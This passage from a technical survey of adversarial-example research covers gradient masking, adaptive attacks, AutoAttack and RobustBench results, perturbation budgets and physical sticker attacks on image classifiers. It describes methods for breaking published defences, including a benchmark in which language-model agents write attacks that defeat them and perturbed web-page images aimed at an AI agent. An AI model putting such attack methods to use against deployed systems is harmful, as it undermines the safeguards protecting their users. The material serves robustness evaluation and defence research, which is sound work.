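Random resizing and padding has about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging gradients over a sample of the combinations at each step reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Another group tested its randomised defence with a single gradient step and a single random draw. Averaging gradients over ten draws per step reduced that defence's accuracy to 0% too.

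The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them was Mądry's. Athalye's group could not reduce the robust accuracy of either below its published figure.

They also list signs that a gradient attack is failing:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
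- A larger budget doesn't produce more errors.
- An attack with no budget at all fails on some images. Such an attack could replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed.

The published results for thermometer encoding already contained the second sign. Perturbations computed on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Mądry's MNIST network shows a weaker form of the same sign. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy by two points more than the improved versions of PGD did. The list of signs is not complete, and a model that shows none of them may still have masked gradients.

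### Attacks made for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of how a particular defence works. By 2020 most researchers agreed that a new defence needed such a test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of writing. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, each built on a different idea, and beat all thirteen. Under these attacks, most of the defences were no more accurate than an undefended baseline. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

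Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Many of the designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without asking whether it suited their own. Tramèr and colleagues mostly made the attacks simpler. For seven defences, it helped to attack the whole defence, including any step that processes the image first. For six, they identified the one or two components on which the defence depended. For six, including some already counted, they changed the attack's goal, for example by aiming at a particular wrong label. To get past a defence that detects adversarial examples, they sometimes took a real photograph from another class and altered the image they were attacking with until its internal values in the network matched the photograph's.

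In five cases the original loss function was flawed, and more computing power could not have fixed the problem. An attack can maximise its loss perfectly and still not fool the classifier if a high loss doesn't correspond to a wrong answer. The previous section gave a mild example, in which cross-entropy was higher for a correct prediction than for a wrong one. The mismatch can be much worse in losses built for complicated defences, with extra terms for each component.

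The most common of these changes applied to only seven of the thirteen defences. Tramèr's group concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that someone has to tailor them to each defence.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows the same pattern. It adds visible perturbations to images of web-shop pages and tests defences that clean the images before an AI agent reads them. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attack took no account of the defence and 8.3% when it did. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The attack that took account of JPEG compression was BPDA, which Athalye's group had used against the same defence eight years earlier. With a more elaborate cleaning method based on an image generator, accuracy fell from 45% to 30%, but that test used only 20 pages, too few to tell how much of the drop was due to chance.

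### AutoAttack

Fitting an attack to every defence takes expert time, and two experts may do it differently. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, gives every model the same test with no settings to choose. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, so the final figure reflects all four combined.

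The first part is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It adjusts its own step size, which removes one common reason for a high figure.

The second part is Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. It divides the margin loss from the previous section by another difference between raw scores:

ratio loss = (largest z among the wrong classes − z of the correct class) / (largest z − third-largest z)

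If the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the correct class has the 5, the loss is (3 − 5) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 gives −2,000 / 4,000, which is still −0.5. An attack using this loss therefore catches models that seem robust only because their scores are badly scaled.

The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, trying one wrong class at a time. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget and follows the steepest increase in loss, so it is liable to miss an adversarial example that lies just inside the budget, as Tjeng's exact checks on MNIST showed. FAB's search for the nearest boundary between two classes is better suited to such images.

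The fourth part, Square Attack, changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. If it beats the three gradient attacks by a wide margin, something is wrong with the gradients.

According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack gives a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for almost every model. The RobustBench ranking excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image. These features are close to the three causes of obfuscated gradients, and no standard attack handles them reliably. AutoAttack also flags its own results when they look doubtful. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the ranking then shows the lower figure in a separate column.

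### What the RobustBench figures show

The figures below are from the CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, as of 2 April 2026. The "best known" column gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Network with provable accuracy (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
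| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

The ordinary network has a clean accuracy of almost 95% but misclassifies every image under attack, so clean accuracy does not show how a model behaves under attack. Robust accuracy rose by nearly 30 points from Mądry's network to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which leads the ranking, and clean accuracy rose as well.

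A robust accuracy figure combines two kinds of error. The leading network misclassifies 6.3% of the images without any attack, and attacks cause it to misclassify another 20.0%. It therefore still classifies 79% of the images it originally got right correctly under attack. That share is 51% for Mądry's network and 73% for the network with provable accuracy. The network with provable accuracy is thus fairly stable under attack, and its robust accuracy is low mostly because it misclassifies many images even without one.

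The size of the test set also limits how precise the accuracy figure is. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 74%, the random choice of images can shift the figure by about 0.9 points either way. Comparisons between models in the ranking are somewhat more exact because the models are tested on the same images, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that a model would also do better on images from elsewhere.

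### Where AutoAttack is too generous

Each layer of the k-Winners-Take-All network keeps only its largest values and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch many values on or off and make the scores jump. Its designers intended this to spoil the gradients. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is one of the warning signs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, together with one more run of Auto-PGD, lowered it to 7.40%. Tramèr's group reduced the accuracy of a different k-Winners-Take-All network to as low as 0.16%.

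MeanSparse is a more instructive case, because it concerns the top of the ranking. It is an operation that its designers insert into an already trained network to remove small variations in the internal values. They inserted it into the leading network, and under AutoAttack accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. Then Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced it to 73.10%, below the score of the network without the addition. The same thing has happened elsewhere in RobustBench, including in its ranking for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes instead of ten:

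| Original network | Addition | Original, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rank 1 | MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 4 | MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 11 | Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, rank 1 | MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the addition appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but not after a further attack. The third row is the most striking because perturbations made against the original network, in a transfer attack, fooled the modified network more often than attacks on the modified network itself. The further attacks removed the evidence that the additions help, but they don't prove that the additions do harm. Every figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks might also lower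 the figures for the original networks.

For plain adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack is much harder to improve on. MALT, a newer attack, lowered the leading CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. Several other networks in the two rankings have lost less than a tenth of a point to additional attacks. For most entries the two columns agree exactly, although that may only mean that nobody has tried another attack.

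### How far common attacks fall short

Many evaluators run an attack from a software library with its default settings instead of using AutoAttack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, allowing each implementation at most 2,000 passes through the network per image.

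Their measure, called optimality, doesn't depend on a single budget. For each attack, they plot a model's accuracy against the budget and take the area under the curve. A good attack makes accuracy fall early, so its area is small. They also draw a best curve, using the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. With ρ for the clean accuracy, ε₀ for the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and A for an area up to that budget:

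optimality = (ρε₀ − A of this attack) / (ρε₀ − A of the best curve)

For example, if clean accuracy is 90% and the best curve reaches zero at 0.10, then ρε₀ is 0.09. If the area under the best curve is 0.03 and the area under an attack's curve is 0.045, the attack's optimality is (0.09 − 0.045) / (0.09 − 0.03), or 75%. An attack that matched the best curve on every image would score 100%.

The results for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 vary widely:

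| Attack | Optimality |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, aimed at several wrong labels in turn | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD, original code | 97.5% |
| Basic iterative method (like PGD, without the random start) | 94.6% |
| Auto-PGD, as implemented in the ART library | 77.5% |
| FGSM, worst implementation | 62.9% |
| DeepFool, as implemented in the Foolbox library | 46.8% |

The best version of ordinary PGD came just below the basic iterative method, so a well-written PGD with enough steps is close to the best that gradient attacks can do on these models. Even the top attack missed something, which Cinà and colleagues take as an argument for combining several. The best curve pools only the results of the attacks they tried, so even a score of 100% would not mean that an attack had found the true worst case.

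The two rows for the original and ART versions of Auto-PGD describe the same algorithm. The gap is even larger for ℓ1 perturbations, where the original scores 90.9% and the ART version about 26%. The ART version starts from five random points by default, and the original from one. More restarts usually strengthen an attack, but they weakened this one because the total number of passes was fixed and it ran out before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet, however, the original code did badly, scoring 39.1% for ℓ∞ against 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. The original code used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the ratio loss. The benchmark also revealed five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

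An evaluator who picks the wrong library may therefore report a robust accuracy that is much too high without making any visible mistake. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) connects this problem to regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a certificate based on a weak attack could be worthless.

### Can AI agents break defences unaided?

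More than thirty published defences have failed under later analysis, but there are thousands of papers on the subject and few experts have time to check them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether language models could do this checking. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run, many of them badly documented. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have short, clean code. An agent received a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that produced altered images. The agent succeeded if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the original images.

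The task had four stages, which match the steps a person would take: making the defence run on an image, making it produce gradients, carrying out FGSM, and extending this to PGD. Of the 51 research defences, the best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last. Most of the failures after the first stage came from missing or useless gradients. In one case, a model replaced a step that had no gradient with one that returned the sum of the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. The agent never found the right repair when gradients existed but led in the wrong direction, so it was weakest at the kind of repair that had broken the defences of 2018.

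None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Giving the agents the paper that described the defence didn't help, and sometimes made them perform worse. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in model fees.

Success on the course exercises did not predict success on the research defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defences, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences. By July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%, and that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

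These results weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, though they don't overturn it. Cutting accuracy to half its clean value is a modest target, and published attacks had already broken some of the research defences, so the models may have seen working attacks in training. The benchmark's designers also caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't settle whether the method itself fails. But the newest of these models date from the first half of 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, and the share of defences they can break is now probably well above 37%.

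## What the perturbation budget stands for

Most of the robust accuracy figures so far use one budget, ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. It lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and the green and blue values of the same pixel can change independently.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, credits Mądry's group with setting this standard for CIFAR-10. The group's budget for MNIST, 0.3, is almost ten times as large. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, trained the same MNIST network against PGD at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3, the network classified 91.1% of the attacked digits correctly. At 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35%, even on unaltered digits, which is the score it would get by labelling every digit "1". From 0.5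 upwards, no training method could work, because the attacker can turn every pixel of every digit the same mid-grey. Some robustness is possible at 0.4, where one of the networks that Tjeng's group checked exactly had a true robust accuracy of 51%. The customary 0.3 is therefore close to the largest budget at which PGD training works for this network, regardless of whether people can see changes of that size.

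Other norms have customary budgets too. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞, 3.0 for ℓ2 and 40 for ℓ1 on ImageNet. They write that benchmarks test a model at a single, arbitrary value.

People who are looking for changes of 8/255 can usually see them, though researchers often describe changes of up to that size as imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people each judged whether 50 bird images, 224 pixels square, had been tampered with. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others attacked with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They recognised most of the attacked images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, but did poorly at 1/255. They had seen examples beforehand,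 so a casual viewer would probably notice less. A person who notices a faint pattern over a bird can still see that it is a bird, which is what matters for the test.

### Why the allowed set is a norm ball

After every step, PGD has to bring the perturbation back into the allowed set. This takes almost no computation when the set is a norm ball, the set of all perturbations no larger than ε, because the program only has to clip or shrink the perturbation. The definition of an adversarial example would better fit the set of all changes after which a person would still see a cat, but no formula describes that set, so a person would have to judge the image at every step.

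The norm ball also lets evaluators reuse the original labels. To count an error, an evaluator has to know what the altered image shows, and nobody can relabel millions of altered images by hand. If no change within the ball affects what the picture shows, the original label still applies. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. According to the paper, co-author Goodfellow's group had meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems.

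### One point on a curve

A robust accuracy figure gives the result at one budget only. For a fuller picture, take the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image, and call its size d. For an image that the model gets wrong without any attack, d is zero. The robust accuracy at budget ε is then

ρ(ε) = share of test images with d > ε

Suppose that five images have d = 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12, in brightness steps. Accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% at a budget of ε = 4, 40% at 8, 20% at 10 and zero at 12. Plotting accuracy against ε gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and never rises.

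The paper with the bird survey also tested CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at several budgets. The table shows three versions of one wide network. The third was trained with the paper's own method, which keeps perturbations away from the parts of each image that matter most to its label.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.03% | 0.0% |
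| PGD | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| PGD, sparing the important parts | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

The ordinary network has already lost most of its accuracy at 1/255, where people rarely notice the change, and it scores zero at 8/255. The third network is slightly more accurate than the other robust network up to 1/255, about equal at 2/255 and nine points worse at 8/255. Someone who expects only very faint perturbations might prefer the third network, although it would rank well behind at the standard budget.

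Scionis and colleagues looked for such reversals among 30 robust models by ranking them under AutoAttack at ten budgets. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two in the ℓ∞ ranking. Under ℓ∞, however, they found only one pair of models that changed order beyond the standard budget.

They also drew whole curves with minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Their version of Auto-PGD, for example, shrinks its budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure. One search per image is enough to draw a curve, which is again only an upper bound. They propose ranking models by the area under this curve, which avoids choosing an ε. But the area averages over budgets, so two models with equal areas can differ in how well they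 resist the smallest changes.

### When the ball is too generous

If some changes within the ball alter what a picture shows, the benchmark counts a classifier as wrong for giving the label a person would give. Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often this happens. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team labeled each of these attacked images with one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They then did the same with the unaltered originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

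The three people were 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Nobody tested whether they would be right about all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. If they were, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, which implies about 64% on the 2,629 difficult images. GPT-4 got 44% of those difficult images right, which would put it at 85.31% overall on the same assumption.

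Bartoldson's team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. The paper's often-quoted "roughly 10%" is instead the share that an average participant got wrong. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced something that looked like another class. In the rest, they could see no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

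The study is small, and all its participants worked on the project. They also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, so some of the 727 images were probably hard to read already. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the network, and a search aimed at human vision instead might find label-changing perturbations for more of the images.

Some informal evidence also comes from a lecture described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The audience saw two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had.

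Bartoldson's team reached a similar ceiling from another direction. They trained networks of eight sizes on various amounts of synthetic data and fitted the loss under attack with a formula:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants that the team estimated from the results, though the full version lets B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms, but E remains. When the formula's output is converted to accuracy, it levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing. Matching the human estimate would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips.

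The agreement between the two ceilings is suggestive but could be a coincidence. The study used a little over 10²² operations in total, so the formula has to hold over a range about a hundred million times as wide. The formula also describes only one type of network and one way of training it, and a better method could have a different ceiling. The human study is stronger evidence that some of the errors counted at 8/255 aren't really errors. But it used tiny images, and the share of such cases may differ for large photographs.

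### When the ball is too narrow

Many changes that preserve a picture's meaning far exceed the perturbation budget. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) gives rotations and shifts as examples. A person would hardly notice if a white shape on a black background moved sideways by one pixel, but the move changes values along the shape's edge by up to 255 steps, or 32 times the usual budget.

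Engstrom's group allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height, which is three pixels for CIFAR-10. The attacker controls only the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift, so the group could try a grid of 775 combinations on each image and keep the worst. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Even random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by up to 30%. Gradient search, which works well on pixels, did much worse than the grid because the loss has many local maxima as the angle and shift vary.

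A rotation of 30 degrees is easy to see, but a tilted car should still be classified as a car. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations did not protect networks from such transformations, and combining a rotation with a pixel attack lowered accuracy more than either did alone. Training on the transformations themselves did help. On ImageNet, a network trained on the worst of ten random transformations kept 56% accuracy when its answer was decided by a vote over several transformed copies of each image.

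Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry's MNIST network with a cruder attack, which could change any pixel more than two pixels away from the digit's strokes by any amount. Every digit remained readable, and accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network and found an error within six tries half of the time.

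Raising ε doesn't solve the problem, because a larger ball includes more images that the original label no longer fits as well as more that it still does. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures by Wang and Bovik that are all the same ℓ2 distance from one photograph, although some look much more like it than others. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite 2018 work by Sharif and colleagues that criticised norms as a measure of how alike two images look.

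### Robustness in another norm

A classifier that withstands perturbations within one norm ball may fail in another. Sharma and Chen attacked Mądry's robust MNIST network with perturbations that keep the sum of all changes small but can turn single pixels from black to white. They built these perturbations against three ordinary networks and then tried them on the robust one, using 1,000 digits. At a medium setting of the attack, the robust network misread 94.5% of the digits. The changes added up to 34 on average, with each pixel measured on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD perturbations at ε = 0.8 made the network misread almost every digit, but their changes added up to 270 and covered the whole image with noise. Sharma and Chen judged by eye, without a panel of viewers, that their own images looked less distorted.

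The largest recent comparison, by Scionis and colleagues, tested the 30 models under several norms with 1,000 images each. The table covers five of the CIFAR-10 networks and gives each one's lowest accuracy under either AutoAttack or the researchers' own sets of attacks.

| Perturbations used in training | ℓ1, up to 12 | ℓ2, up to 0.5 | ℓ∞, up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.5% |
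| ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The network in the first row came first of the 20 in the ℓ∞ ranking by area. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, an attacker can move every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about one brightness step, or move 12 values across the full brightness range. The first change is well inside the ℓ∞ ball, but the second is outside it, and the network wasn't trained on such changes. The network in the last row led the ℓ0 ranking and has almost no resistance to the other attacks. The networks also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. The results in each column also depend on the budget researchers use, and the first network would do better with a much smaller ℓ1 budget.

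One way to combine the columns is union accuracy, the share of images that a model gets right under attacks in all the norms. It can't exceed the lowest figure for a single norm (*S2O*, 2026), so the first network's union accuracy is at most 7.8%. Talluri found a smaller drop in ten RobustBench networks, whose accuracy in their worst norm averaged 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. That test used fewer attacks and ℓ1 budgets of at most 10.

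### Who could make such a change to a car's images

PGD adds its perturbation to a finished image. To do this to a car, an attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the recognition model, for instance by breaking into the car's computer or tampering with the link from the camera. Someone with that access could erase a stop sign from the image or replace the image entirely. No person checks the frames while the car is driving, so the attacker has little reason to keep the change within eight brightness steps. A faint perturbation might be harder to find in recordings after a crash, but the attacker could still use a larger one if the faint one failed.

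Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted attacker may change a given image only in ways that nobody can detect. Others may change it visibly as long as its content survives, or may submit anything that looks unsuspicious, anything that carries a certain message, or anything at all. Gilmer and colleagues found plenty of real cases of these freer attackers. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the worse picture. Spammers design pictures from scratch. But the researchers found no convincing real case of an attacker who must remain undetectable, although well over fifty papers on defences had assumed something close to this restriction.

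Those papers only occasionally mentioned a real-world threat, perhaps most often a street sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer's team replied that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag or a picture of another sign. Knocking it over works against every model, from every angle and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind knocks some over and some junctions lack signs they should have. The team added that a classifier isn't obviously an improvement if it resists invisible changes better but reads ordinary signs worse.

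That last point used to carry more weight than it does now. PGD training had cost Mądry's network eight points of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. An attacker could simply submit ordinary pictures until the model got one wrong, and would succeed sooner against the defended network. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here and set out his view in a separate passage of the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He wanted designers to estimate how often attackers would appear. If a share p of the inputs comes from attackers, the expected accuracy is

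(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy

RobustBench's figures imply that Mądry's network beats the ordinary one if p is above about 15%. Bartoldson's network, which loses only one percentage point of clean accuracy, does so if p is above about 1.5%. The calculation assumes the attackers keep within the ball, and the stop-sign argument gives reasons to doubt that they would.

### What the small test is still good for

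One defence of the norm ball makes no claim about security. A person gives the same answer when every pixel changes by one or two brightness steps. If a network's answer changes, it must be using the image differently, and that is worth studying even if nobody ever attacks the network. Goodfellow defends research on small perturbations partly for this reason.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) tries to measure the difference. For each class, its three researchers consider all the images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They find members of this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate in how many independent directions the images vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

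(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along a single direction, and 3,072 if it is spread evenly over all the directions of a CIFAR-10 image.

Real photographs of a class score about 10. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class score about 3,060, and nearly all of them look like noise to a person. The volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension, which is why the title includes "exponential". The researchers argue that this high dimension also explains adversarial examples, because a set that extends in almost every direction passes close to every picture, so a picture of a dog is never far from an image the network classifies as a cat. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random image to such a set fell from about 500 to about 50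 as the set went from few dimensions to all of them.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, although nobody had trained them for that. The sets of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. For a few of these networks' classes, the search from noise ended in a recognisable horse, dog or deer. This supports the idea that robust accuracy partly measures how closely a network's vision resembles a person's, and it fits Bartoldson's finding that attacks on a very robust network often change what people see too.

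The evidence is only a correlation, though, and a search that starts from noise is likely to end at something noisy. The results for other norms also count against a strong version of the claim. If the leading ℓ∞ network processed images much as people do, altering a few dots should not reduce its accuracy to 7.8%.

The other defence does concern security. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that a more powerful adversary can always imitate a weaker one. If the set of changes S lies entirely within a larger set T, every error that an attacker can cause using S is also available to an attacker with T:

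robust accuracy under T ≤ robust accuracy under S

An attacker who can edit pixels freely, as long as a person can still recognise the picture, can make all the faint changes that PGD makes, except the few that destroy the label. An ordinary network that gets 5.6% of images right at 2/255 therefore can't do better against this attacker. A test with a small budget can rule a model out even if no real attacker would bother with invisible changes, but passing it doesn't show that the model is safe, as the attack on the background of the MNIST digits demonstrates.

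The inequality is guaranteed only if S lies inside T, which isn't the case when T is the set of images that a car's camera could record after someone alters a sign. T contains large changes that the ball excludes, such as a white sticker on red paint, but the ball also contains changes that nobody could make by altering a sign. For example, a PGD perturbation can raise one pixel by eight steps and lower its neighbour by eight across the whole image, including the sky and the road behind the sign. The two sets overlap only where a physical change is faint, and PGD also searches outside that overlap. A network with 0% accuracy under PGD may therefore still read every sign that a particular attacker can alter.

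## What a physical attacker can change that a pixel budget leaves out

Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes the scene before the camera turns it into an image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies such attacks as physical because they manipulate real-world signals, such as road signs and flashlights, instead of pixel values.

### The image as a function of the scene

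In the digital test, the altered image is x + δ, and the attacker chooses every entry of δ. In a physical attack, the image is a function, R, of four things:

x = R(objects, viewpoint, light, camera)

"Objects" means the shapes and surface colours of everything in view. "Camera" includes the lens, the sensor and the software that turns the sensor's readings into a finished picture. An attacker who replaces the objects with objects′, or the light with light′, causes the perturbation

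δ = R(objects′, viewpoint, light′, camera) − R(objects, viewpoint, light, camera)

The attacker designs the sticker once, but δ is different in every frame because the viewpoint and the light change. Suppose white paint reflects 90% of the light and a black sticker on it reflects 5%. In strong light the pixel values might be 0.90 and 0.05, so δ is −0.85 wherever the sticker is. At dusk, with 30% as much light, the values fall to 0.27 and 0.015 unless the camera lengthens its exposure, and δ shrinks to about −0.26.

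Designing an attack by computer requires a version of R that a program can evaluate. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a simple one, the patch operator A(p, x, t, l), which pastes a patch p onto an image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a much fuller version in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* to design a pattern for a whole car. One program draws the car from its three-dimensional shape, its surface pattern and the position of each camera. A neural network then blends the drawing into a street scene with realistic lighting. Backpropagation can carry the gradient from the recognition model back through the picture to the car's pattern. The search resembles PGD but adjusts paint colours instead of pixels.

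### A sticker in numbers

In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, a sticker that covers 2% of the image occupies about 1,004 pixels, roughly a 32 by 32 square, or 3,012 colour values. The table compares a sticker that changes each of these values by 0.5, half of the full range, with a faint shift of 8/255 in all 150,528 values and with the customary ImageNet budgets from the previous section.

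| Norm | Sticker | Shift of 8/255 everywhere | Customary budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| ℓ2 | 27.4 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| ℓ1 | 1,506 | 4,722 | 40 |
| ℓ0 | 3,012 | 150,528 | |

The sticker leaves 98% of the image untouched, yet it exceeds all three budgets by a wide margin. Its largest single change is sixteen times 8/255. Its ℓ2 size is more than twice that of the faint shift, although its ℓ1 size is less than a third of the shift's. A sticker this strong could cover only 12 pixels within an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, and none within the ℓ∞ budget. PGD cannot produce such a sticker within these budgets, however many steps it takes.

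The size of the perturbation also depends on where the car is. At twice the distance, the sticker covers a quarter as many pixels and its ℓ2 size halves to 13.7. The ℓ2 size would drop below 3.0 only at about nine times the original distance, where the sticker would cover a dozen pixels. A pixel budget therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed limit on what someone may stick to a sign.

Researchers who study sticker attacks usually limit the area of the perturbation instead of its strength. An adversarial patch is a perturbation that is confined to one region but can change that region by any amount.

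### Where the physical attacker is weaker

The sticker can make strong changes, but less precisely than PGD. PGD can set each of the 150,528 values separately, while the sticker affects at most 3,012. *DPatch* (2018), a paper on attacking object detectors, notes that most earlier attacks changed every pixel by a small amount, which is usually not feasible against webcams and autonomous vehicles.

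Even on the sign itself, fine patterns may not show up in the camera's picture. Suppose someone prints a checkerboard of slightly lighter and darker squares, each one pixel wide in the picture. If the camera then moves enough to shift the image sideways by half a pixel, each pixel takes in half of a lighter square and half of a darker one, and the two cancel out.

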